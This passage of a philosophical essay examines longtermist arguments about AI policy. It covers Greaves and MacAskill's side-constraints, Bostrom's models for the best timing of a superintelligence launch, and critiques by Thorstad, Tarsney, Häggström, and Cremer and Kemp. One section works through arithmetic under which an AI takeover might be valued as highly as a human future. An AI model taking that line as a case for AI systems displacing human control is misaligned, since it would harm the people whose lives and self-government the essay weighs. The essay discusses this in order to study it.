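The first premise covers only options that breach no serious side-constraint. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be forbidden however much is at stake, and that others, such as saving one's own child, may always be permitted. In a footnote, they ask whether the long-term benefits of the French Revolution could justify the guillotine. They think not, because constraints this serious are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

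Greaves and MacAskill also limit their argument to far-future benefits that a society can obtain without net harm in the near term. Their second premise covers charitable giving, careers and public spending, and they say it is "possible, but far from obvious" that the far future matters most in much narrower policy decisions. They are also unsure whether their view would still hold if the world already spent 10 percent of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

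The argument therefore supports paying for safety research out of taxes, provided the government may collect those taxes. It does not support torturing an engineer for a password or killing people to stop a training run. Many AI policies fall between these extremes. Forbidding a company to build a system that might kill everyone breaches no obvious constraint, since nobody has a right to expose others to such a danger, but making everybody wear a camera probably does breach one. The dying woman who hopes that AI will find a cure is a harder case. A halt may breach no constraint if it merely fails to help her, but it may breach a serious one if it counts as blocking a rescue that others were about to carry out. Greaves and MacAskill do not list the serious constraints, so we can't tell from their argument how much coercion is acceptable.

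The remaining protection depends on these constraints being close to absolute. According to moderate deontology, a common view in ethics, even serious constraints give way once enough is at stake. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible to kill one to save a million, accepts such a threshold. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, a one-in-100,000 reduction in existential risk is worth 10¹⁹ lives, which would exceed any threshold most moderates have in mind. Anyone who accepts both that estimate and moderate deontology needs a further reason to rule out atrocities. The existence of a better alternative is often a good reason, but a government that believes it has only months left may conclude that it has no alternative.

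### Bostrom's rule

A regulator could not estimate the number of future lives for every decision. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposed a simpler rule for people who want to do good impartially. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If one AI policy gave a 90 percent chance of such an outcome, and another gave 89.9 percent along with earlier cures and faster growth, the rule would favour the first.

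Bostrom offered maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, as a rule of thumb, because preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. The rule contains no side-constraints, so anyone who treated it as a complete guide to policy would lose the exceptions that Greaves and MacAskill keep. It also treats all OK outcomes as equal. A future that most people would enjoy and one that they would merely tolerate both count as OK, provided neither permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

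### People who cannot vote

Bostrom's rule and the stakes-sensitivity argument leave open who should make the decision, but their supporters can add an argument from fairness. A judge should not hear a case in which she has a personal stake, and today's voters have a stake in AI. They would enjoy the cures and growth that come from building it quickly, while most of the people who would lose from a catastrophe have not been born. Even on the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, future people outnumber the living by more than 12,000 to one. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad notes that many political systems give unborn generations no formal voice, and that short election cycles push politicians to deliver immediate results. On this argument, a vote in favour of building AI quickly settles little, because most of the people who would lose from a catastrophe could not take part.

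This is a good reason to doubt that a majority's decision is fair to everyone it affects, but it does not show who else should decide. A toddler's interests count in a custody case, but a stranger may not speak for her just because he claims to understand them. A court appoints a guardian and can dismiss him, and the child can complain about him when she grows up. People in the distant future can do none of this. Those who claim to know their interests also disagree. Yudkowsky would stop the most advanced AI work, while Andreessen would speed it up.

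Anyone who speaks for the future is also a living person with interests. The head of an AI company may profit from speed, and an official who enforces a ban gains power from it. If having a stake disqualifies the majority, it disqualifies these guardians too. Voters also usually cannot remove a self-appointed guardian who turns out to be wrong. It is also unclear whom a guardian would represent. If the answer is everyone who might exist, most of them could be digital, and their interests might conflict with those of later humans.

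Some institutions give future people a voice without taking the decision away from voters. Thorstad mentions commissioners and citizens' assemblies required to represent later generations, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest a sovereign wealth fund whose constitution commits it to long-term goals. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could achieve much, because voters might reject any government that was much more patient than they are. Partly for that reason, the longtermists Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley want governments to base spending on what citizens are willing to pay.

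### Whether the danger ever passes

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate assumes that humanity will last for a million years. Thorstad's model of constant risk gives a much shorter future. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving one more century is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99², and so on. These chances add up to 0.99/0.01, so the expected future is 99 centuries, or about 100. With 10 billion people per century, that future would hold 10¹² lives, a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate and a trillionth of their main one.

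This changes how much we could ask of people alive today. If only existing people count, a halt to AI that causes a million deaths has to lower the risk of extinction by more than one part in 8,000. If the future holds 10¹² lives, one part in a million is enough, and if it holds 10²⁴, one part in 10¹⁸. Even with a constant risk of 1 percent, then, future people matter a lot, and on Greaves and MacAskill's other figures AI safety spending would still save about one life per $100. But imperceptible changes in risk would no longer outweigh the claims of people alive today.

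For the stakes to be astronomical, the risk of extinction has to fall very low and stay there. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18. If the risk stays high for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries like this one, but only 1.6 if the risk falls to 1 percent. If the risk stays high for 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk fell.

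Thorstad then examines reasons to expect such a fall. One is that humanity may become wiser or more united. But some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population, so a world government would protect at most 20 times as many people as they do, which gives it only a moderately stronger reason to act. Another reason, which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in a 2020 economic model, is that people may spend more on safety as they grow richer and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the main dangers, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology, which Aschenbrenner's model does not treat as the source of risk.

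He sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of one entity that can manage every risk. This may be the most direct route to a very long future. But it resembles the entrenched regime that Greaves and MacAskill want to avoid, so the concentration of power that would make the stakes astronomical might also make that future a bad one.

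A longtermist can reply that her argument needs only a modest chance that the risk will fall. If there is a 1 percent chance that later risk will be only one in ten million per century, that possibility adds about 100,000 centuries to the expected future, a thousand times as many as a constant risk of 1 percent gives. The reply is sound for anyone who maximises expected value, but nearly all of the value then comes from a scenario that the longtermist herself thinks will probably not happen, which brings back the worry about fanaticism.

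### How influence fades

Humanity might survive and still undo whatever we achieve. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this process. An effort to improve the far future has to move the world into a better state that lasts, from a worse one that would otherwise have lasted too. A treaty on AI, for example, stops making a difference once governments abandon it, or once they would have signed something similar anyway.

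Tarsney calls events that cancel the effect of an action exogenous nullifying events. Suppose that they arrive at a constant rate of r per year, so that the chance of an effect lasting t years is e^(−rt). If an action raises the probability of the better state by p, and the better state is worth V(t) more in year t, the expected gain is

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt.

Tarsney applies this to two scenarios. In one, humanity stays on Earth and V eventually stops growing. If we treat V as constant, the gain is pV/r. In the other, humanity spreads through space at a steady speed, so the volume it occupies and the value it can produce grow with the cube of time. If V(t) = kt³ and we ignore the delay before settlement begins, the gain is 6pk/r⁴. Halving the rate of nullifying events therefore doubles the gain in the Earth scenario and makes it 16 times larger in the space scenario.

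According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health in poor countries, which would yield 10,000 additional years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. He finds that the case for longtermism is robust if we simply maximise expected value, because the potential value of a civilisation in space can grow faster than our influence fades. But on some plausible views about the world, the advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Greaves and MacAskill respond to the problem of fading influence by concentrating on extinction and AI takeover, which would be unusually hard to reverse, much harder than repealing an ordinary AI law.

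### Whether anyone can tell what helps

Even if some actions would have lasting effects, we may be unable to tell which would help. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Tarsney cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' political forecasts become little better than chance after about five years. We have no comparable data on forecasts over a century or more, and few people in history have predicted the distant effects of their actions.

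Greaves and MacAskill agree that any trivial act, such as going shopping, will have enormous unforeseeable effects. They think we can ignore these effects because we have no reason to expect them to favour going shopping over staying at home. Funding AI safety is different because it is meant to make AI safer, and they consider it too pessimistic to say that such funding is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

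Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to secure a good future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would not have thought of promoting science. We may be missing something equally important. They reply that such ignorance should affect our probabilities, but that we still have to act on the best ones we have. They calculate that spending on AI safety would do less good than spending on bed nets if the future held only 10¹⁴ lives, the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 percent and a billion dollars removed only 0.001 percent of that risk. They think it unreasonable to make all three assumptions at once, but admit that this is contentious and count cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

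Their reply works better for technical research than for politics. They fear both that an AI system will take over and that a dictator will use AI to rule forever, and a policy can make one less likely and the other more likely. A worldwide halt enforced by a few governments might prevent an AI takeover but give those governments the means to entrench themselves. Letting many groups control AI might have the opposite effects. Someone who is sure that the far future matters most may therefore not know whether to support the halt. A larger estimate of future lives does not help her decide, because it raises the stakes equally on both sides.

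### If AI systems inherit the future

An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave no one to settle the stars, but an AI system that killed everyone might settle them itself and create an immense number of other minds. Bostrom's larger estimate of astronomical waste counts simulated minds, and Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On an impartial view that only adds up well-being, it is unclear why replacing us with AI systems would waste anything if their lives could be as good as ours. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says one reason people might deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe is that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

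Longtermists can reply that the value of such a future is deeply uncertain. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious. If they were not, a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. A ruling system that cared only about building temples or, in Bostrom's example, making paperclips might also create a vast workforce without regard for whether the workers suffered. We at least know that humans are conscious and usually care about their own well-being. But this uncertainty doesn't clearly favor either humans or AI systems. Humans may also fill the universe with misery, and AI systems might turn out to be kinder or better at living well.

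Let q be the expected value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Preventing a takeover saves 1 − q of the human-run future's value. If q is 0.9, Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for $100 of AI safety work falls from a trillion lives to 100 billion, which hardly matters to their argument. If q is exactly 1, preventing the takeover has no far-future benefit, and if q is greater than 1, the same arithmetic favours letting AI systems take over. A small change in q around 1 therefore reverses the advice, and no one has evidence precise enough to rule out such a change. Some people would prefer a human future even if an AI one contained just as much well-being, but that preference relies on an attachment to humanity that impartial arithmetic leaves out. Governments have a simpler reason to prevent a takeover, because it might kill the people alive at the time or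 take away their control over their own lives.

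## The case for deciding by the interests of people now alive

A government that cared only about its living citizens would still want to prevent an AI takeover, but it would also have to count everyone who dies of disease while it waits for AI to become safer. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that safety matters far more than speed. In his 2026 working paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", he leaves future generations out of the calculation and asks when a launch would be best for people who already exist.

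He first points out that people now alive are not safe without superintelligence. About 170,000 of them die every day, and on present trends the rest will die within a few decades. He thinks a superintelligence that did what we wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. A patient may reasonably accept a high risk of dying in the operation, and may also wait a while for a better surgeon.

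### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 percent a year and gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

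(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because it cured many diseases but not ageing, the limit would be 33 percent.

The general formula also allows for better lives. Let m₀ and m₁ be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

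x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97.1 to 98.6 percent in the first case and from 33 to 67 percent in the second.

When critics attacked the 97 percent figure online, Bostrom replied that he had not called such a risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises at any lower risk, and he adds other considerations later in the paper. But the figure also depends on his assumption throughout that death is the worst possible outcome and that life after a successful launch has a positive quality. One reader objected that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. By the same arithmetic, a 1 percent chance of 1,400 terrible years could cancel out a 1 percent chance of 1,400 good ones.

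### How long to wait

In practice, we could launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a constant rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

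t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if this comes out at zero or less.

This result is easier to understand as a rule that we should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk every year, this threshold is about 19 percent. The average person in the model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's wait. That wait is worthwhile when the risk is 50 percent, because research lowers it by five percentage points, but not when the risk is 10 percent and research lowers it by only one.

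These are some of the best waiting times that Bostrom reports:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
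| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(His own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research is fast, the risk soon becomes much smaller, and if research achieves nothing, people die while waiting for no benefit. When research makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the model even at a 95 percent risk, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth 70 years on average, and people would otherwise have only 40.

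### Impatience, better lives and caution

In the model, a year of life 900 years from now is worth as much as next year. Many people would disagree, and Bostrom also tries discounting later years at 3 percent annually. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years of life today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. With discounting, superintelligence less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life instead of multiplying it by 35, and the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting thus reduces the value of very long lives for the same reason it reduces the value of the billion-year future in "Astronomical Waste".

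With discounting, some of the waiting times become absurdly long. For an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives 612 years. For almost everyone now alive, waiting that long would amount to never launching.

If life after the launch would be twice as good as well as longer, the best date is earlier. Discounting then shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. When the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would only be longer, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life would also be twice as good.

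The prospect of a better life can justify only so much risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and the risk falling by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34 percent, because waiting would still improve the chance of getting that life.

Finally, people may value their first extra decades more than later ones. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula for diminishing returns, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. He takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. The table shows the effect of each change when risk falls by 10 percent a year.

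| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, better life and diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

All of these results rely on a simplification that overstates the harm of waiting. To give the average person 40 more years, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, 205 million out of 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, more than three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies. Real death rates start lower and rise as people age. Using today's death rate in the formula lowers the risk at which to stop waiting from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The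 correct figure for a wait of several years is somewhere between the two, since today's population will grow older in the meantime. Bostrom's conclusion that moderate waits are usually best may still hold, but the waits in his tables are probably too short.

### One point of risk against one year of delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day also allows a rougher comparison, which he does not make. At that rate, a year's delay would lose at most 62 million lives. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. For them, that reduction is therefore worth about 1.3 years of delay, compared with over 10 million years in Bostrom's 2003 paper.

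This calculation assumes that AI would end all these deaths the moment it arrived. No medicine reaches everyone that quickly, and some people would still die in accidents and wars. If AI prevented only half of the deaths, a point of risk would be worth 2.6 years. The calculation also counts every death equally, although extinction would kill children with most of their lives ahead of them, while most deaths from disease come later in life. This difference in age would matter a lot if AI could only cure diseases, but hardly at all if survivors could all expect to live another 1,400 years.

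If AI would otherwise have ended all deaths, a ten-year halt would result in up to 620 million deaths among people now alive. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would save 82 million of today's people in expectation. Judged by their interests, the halt would be justified only if it lowered the risk by at least about 7.6 points, whereas on the impersonal view a one-point reduction would easily justify it.

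On these models, the astronomical view implies that living people should wait longer for AI, and the case for speed rests mainly on the interests of those who will die soon. A company might well still use the prospect of trillions of future people as an excuse to gamble with everyone's life, as many critics fear.

Binder's earlier paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), reaches a similar conclusion. Binder weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised to find that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. They can expect to die of old age within decades, whereas humanity may last far longer.

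The impersonal view could still favour speed if the risk of nuclear war or engineered plagues kept growing during a long halt, since waiting might then leave humanity less likely to survive. The reason to hurry would then be humanity's safety, and the lives lost to delay would matter little. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, so he does not say in the paper when he thinks superintelligence should arrive, all things considered.

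### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom distinguishes between the time it takes to build a superintelligence and any deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers could then experiment on the system itself rather than on weaker ones, and could use it to help with their work.

He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, by 25 percent over the next year, and more slowly after that. The first 1.3 years therefore remove nearly half of the risk. Before the system exists, when risk falls by 5 percent a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years.

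Suppose that superintelligence is five years away and that launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk. In Bostrom's model, the best pause after those five years is 1.3 years. If we could also speed up development, the best plan would be to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If the initial risk were 80 percent, it would be better to use all five years and then pause for 2.2 years. Bostrom describes the usual result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch.

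Bostrom assumes the rates of progress, and no one has measured how quickly researchers could make such a system safe. It is also dangerous to follow the advice to rush without following the advice to pause. On his figures, rushing to build the system and then pausing for 1.3 years would cut the risk at launch from 50 percent to 26 percent. Building it on schedule and launching without a pause would give a risk of 39 percent. If developers rushed and competition then made a pause impossible, the risk would still be 50 percent. Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause alone for 1.3 years and stay in front. Someone who doubts that companies or governments will pause when the time comes has good reason to reject the advice to rush.

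In another version of the model, the length of the pause depends on test results. Researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it each time they have removed another 20 percent of the risk. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30 percent of the time. The developer launches early after good results and waits after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. Bostrom notes that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

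He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. If it exempts national security, research may move into military programmes with less public oversight. If it stops AI training but lets chips keep improving, a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability may follow when it ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent, or the authorities that enforce it may become tyrannical.

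These risks depend on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company with a clear lead to use some of that lead to work on safety, since the pause ends on its own once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to bring bureaucracy or militarisation. A worldwide ban could stop research from moving abroad, but enforcing it would prevent any country from resuming. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their largest data centres are idle. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 wanted governments to prepare the tools for something similar.

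All these warnings are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are, and rushing can also go wrong in many ways. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average of 40 remaining years of life combines people whose interests conflict. When we apply Bostrom's formula with risk falling by 10 percent a year, someone with five years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 65 percent, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11 percent. A launch at 19 percent, the threshold for someone with 40 years left, would be too late for the first person and too early for the second.

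Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that fairness favours an earlier launch. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should pay special attention to people who are old, sick or poor. These people have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and many of them, like the woman with a fatal illness who hopes for a cure, cannot wait.

One argument for favouring the young is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life. On this view, which Bostrom calls "full cup", the best launch date would be much later, because a catastrophe would deprive the young of a normal lifespan, while the old would gain little from success. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital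 patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their remaining time, but not that they would risk a child's life to extend it.

The argument from fairness also assumes that the poor and the sick would actually receive the new treatments. Bostrom sets aside questions about which people or countries would benefit most, and several readers criticised him for assuming that everyone gets a longer life. Suppose only a tenth of the population received treatment and everyone else lived their remaining 40 years. Average remaining life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would still raise the average at any risk below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face that risk for no extra years. A government would need to secure the poor's access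 to the treatments before it could honestly ask them to share the danger.

Another reader questioned whether the choice is between superintelligence and early death, since medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He says that if we were confident age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people would still be alive to benefit. He tests the effect of lower death rates but never estimates how likely they are. He told readers that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, a pause after such AI arrives would lead to fewer deaths than his main models imply.

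### Living people care about more than their own years

People alive today also want things that can't be measured in years of their own lives. They want their children to do well, and many would be horrified to learn that humanity was about to end, even if they would die peacefully first. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake. When a critic pointed out that people also want the world not to end, Bostrom agreed and said this belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

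That omission makes a large difference to the results. One reader proposed that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the initial risk were 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would drop from 19 percent to about 6. Life expectancy changes slowly near the best launch date, so people can make humanity much safer by giving up a modest amount of it, and they could want to do so whatever they believe about trillions of lives.

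Bostrom remarks in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the share of the population that a launch kills. One critic pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most of us would call the first a massacre, but anyone who cares whether humanity continues would consider the second worse, because the first leaves survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. This is a fair defence, but it relies on moral distinctions that his models leave out. We therefore can't judge whether a launch is permissible by life expectancy alone.

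The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises the paper for considering people's well-being but mostly ignoring their preferences. He suspects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. He has not tested this, and a person with a terminal illness might answer differently. But if he is right, a planner who launched at a 19 percent risk would be overruling most people for what he believed was their own good. Häggström does not oppose all paternalism, but he opposes this kind.

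### Which standard is closer to what governments do

Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter. When readers questioned his approach, he said he would not endorse it all things considered. But he said it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where different moral views would share influence, and he thought its implications were worth working out.

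In the longest exchange, a critic argued that the interests of people now alive shouldn't be the basis for society's decisions, and fortunately aren't. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and want to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. He thought governments neglect the distant future mainly because they cannot predict it, and that this reason does not apply to extinction.

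Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for the present population, often leave later generations with large debts, and care relatively little about people in other countries. He thought that no single moral theory describes what they do, but that "benefit currently existing citizens" comes closer than impartial concern for everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted that governments give future people less weight than present people, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out as long as everyone alive stays happy.

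Each of them is right about a different comparison. Bostrom compares two extreme standards, and present spending is closer to the one that counts only existing people. The infertility example shows that this standard leaves out something most voters probably care about. A government might reasonably give humanity's survival some additional weight without multiplying it by 10²³ possible lives. Bostrom's model also counts deaths in every country equally, which most governments do not. A minister who considered only her own citizens would count far fewer deaths from delay, and might be tempted to launch a system that put the rest of the world at risk.

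### Consent

Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, because that would amount to a ban. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he considers Bostrom's silence on this shockingly elitist.

The surgery comparison makes the silence more noticeable, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult merely because it would raise her life expectancy. When a reader made a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the options to help her choose. Similarly, he said, one can study the effects of launching AI at different times without settling who ought to decide. He also expected the actual process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate,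 so he thought the practical question was how people might influence it.

He is right that an analysis need not include a theory of authority, and "Astronomical Waste" did not include one either. But the comparison with surgery fails in one important way, because each patient can refuse an operation without stopping others from having it, whereas a superintelligence that might kill everyone endangers even those who would refuse the risk. The majority vote that Häggström proposes would make the decision more legitimate but would still impose the risk on the minority.

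Häggström also objects to the way Bostrom limits his claims. Bostrom states that the paper considers only existing people, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless policies that his memorable phrases encourage. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He fears that politicians will take the paper literally, or that Amodei will see it as another reason to press ahead.

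The criticism is partly unfair. The paper states its limits clearly. Häggström cites the launch at 95 percent risk, which is the best choice only if safety research achieves nothing or almost nothing and later years count nearly as much as the present one. But when another reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speed, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said it had happened with much of his other work.

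## The charge that one value system is being imposed

Häggström's complaint about consent concerned a single paper. Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a broader complaint in *Democratising Risk* about existential risk studies, a field Bostrom helped to found. Both had worked in it, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They think the study of human extinction is valuable and overdue, but they object that the field has approached it through one unusual set of values and then advised governments on policies that would bind people who don't share those values. Their revised version, the book chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024), is the fullest statement of the charge.

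### The techno-utopian approach

They call this set of values the techno-utopian approach and find three beliefs in it. Transhumanism holds that it is good for people to use technology to become more than human, for example by living far longer, thinking better and feeling more pleasure. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, which includes bringing more happy people into existence. The third belief is strong longtermism, which Greaves and MacAskill defend. The beliefs reinforce one another because transhumanism raises the value of each future life, total utilitarianism adds up the well-being in all those lives, and strong longtermism gives that total priority over present needs.

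Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, so a writer can fit it without accepting every part. This makes the label easy to apply too widely. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population leaves out space settlement and conscious machines, so their argument doesn't depend on transhumanism. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, add that longtermists who mention digital minds usually want to show how large the future population might be, not to propose creating such minds.

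Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people who reject utilitarianism should accept strong longtermism, but Cremer and Kemp find this case weak so far. Other moral theories give us reasons to prevent extinction, such as duties to the next generations, but those reasons do not imply that most of what matters lies in the far future. Contractualism, for instance, requires that we be able to justify our actions to each individual they affect. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this theory is largely incompatible with longtermism.

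### How few people hold these views

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Total utilitarians must be a smaller group. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, which found that 90 percent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered only one association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would accept some or all of its ideas. Still, it would be surprising if most of the world held all three beliefs.

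They concede that an unrepresentative view can be right, since opponents of slavery were once a small minority. But they argue that because philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, a field that relies on a single theory that few people hold risks a serious mistake that everyone else would have to live with. They want researchers to find out what the public thinks about extinction and to give strong arguments when they dismiss those views.

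A longtermist can accept all this uncertainty and still see no harm in a field full of longtermists. People with different values can specialise, and each group does best by its own standards if it works on what it cares about most. Vegetarians run many animal charities, and nobody asks them to hire meat-eaters in proportion to the population. If the people who worry most about extinction don't study it, perhaps nobody will.

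This is a good defence of a research programme, but it is weaker once the specialists' advice becomes law. An animal charity can ask me to give up meat, and I can refuse, but I could not refuse a worldwide ban on AI research or a law requiring me to wear a camera around my neck. The more a recommendation would burden people outside the field, the less it helps to say that those people have specialists of their own.

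### A fair society that counts as a catastrophe

According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's founders built these values into the definition of existential risk. One of the four kinds of existential catastrophe Bostrom listed in 2013 is a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", a state close to the highest possible economic productivity and control over nature. On that definition, a nuclear war that soon killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a billion years in which people lived sustainably and as equals but made no major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find it strange to class these two outcomes together.

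The comparison makes sense, however, on the arithmetic of astronomical waste. Ten billion people per century for a billion years comes to 10¹⁷ lives. The Virgo Supercluster could hold 10³⁰ biological lives over the same period, so the fair society on Earth would contain only a ten-trillionth of the possible lives. Anyone who measures a future by the number of good lives in it will see little difference between that society and extinction.

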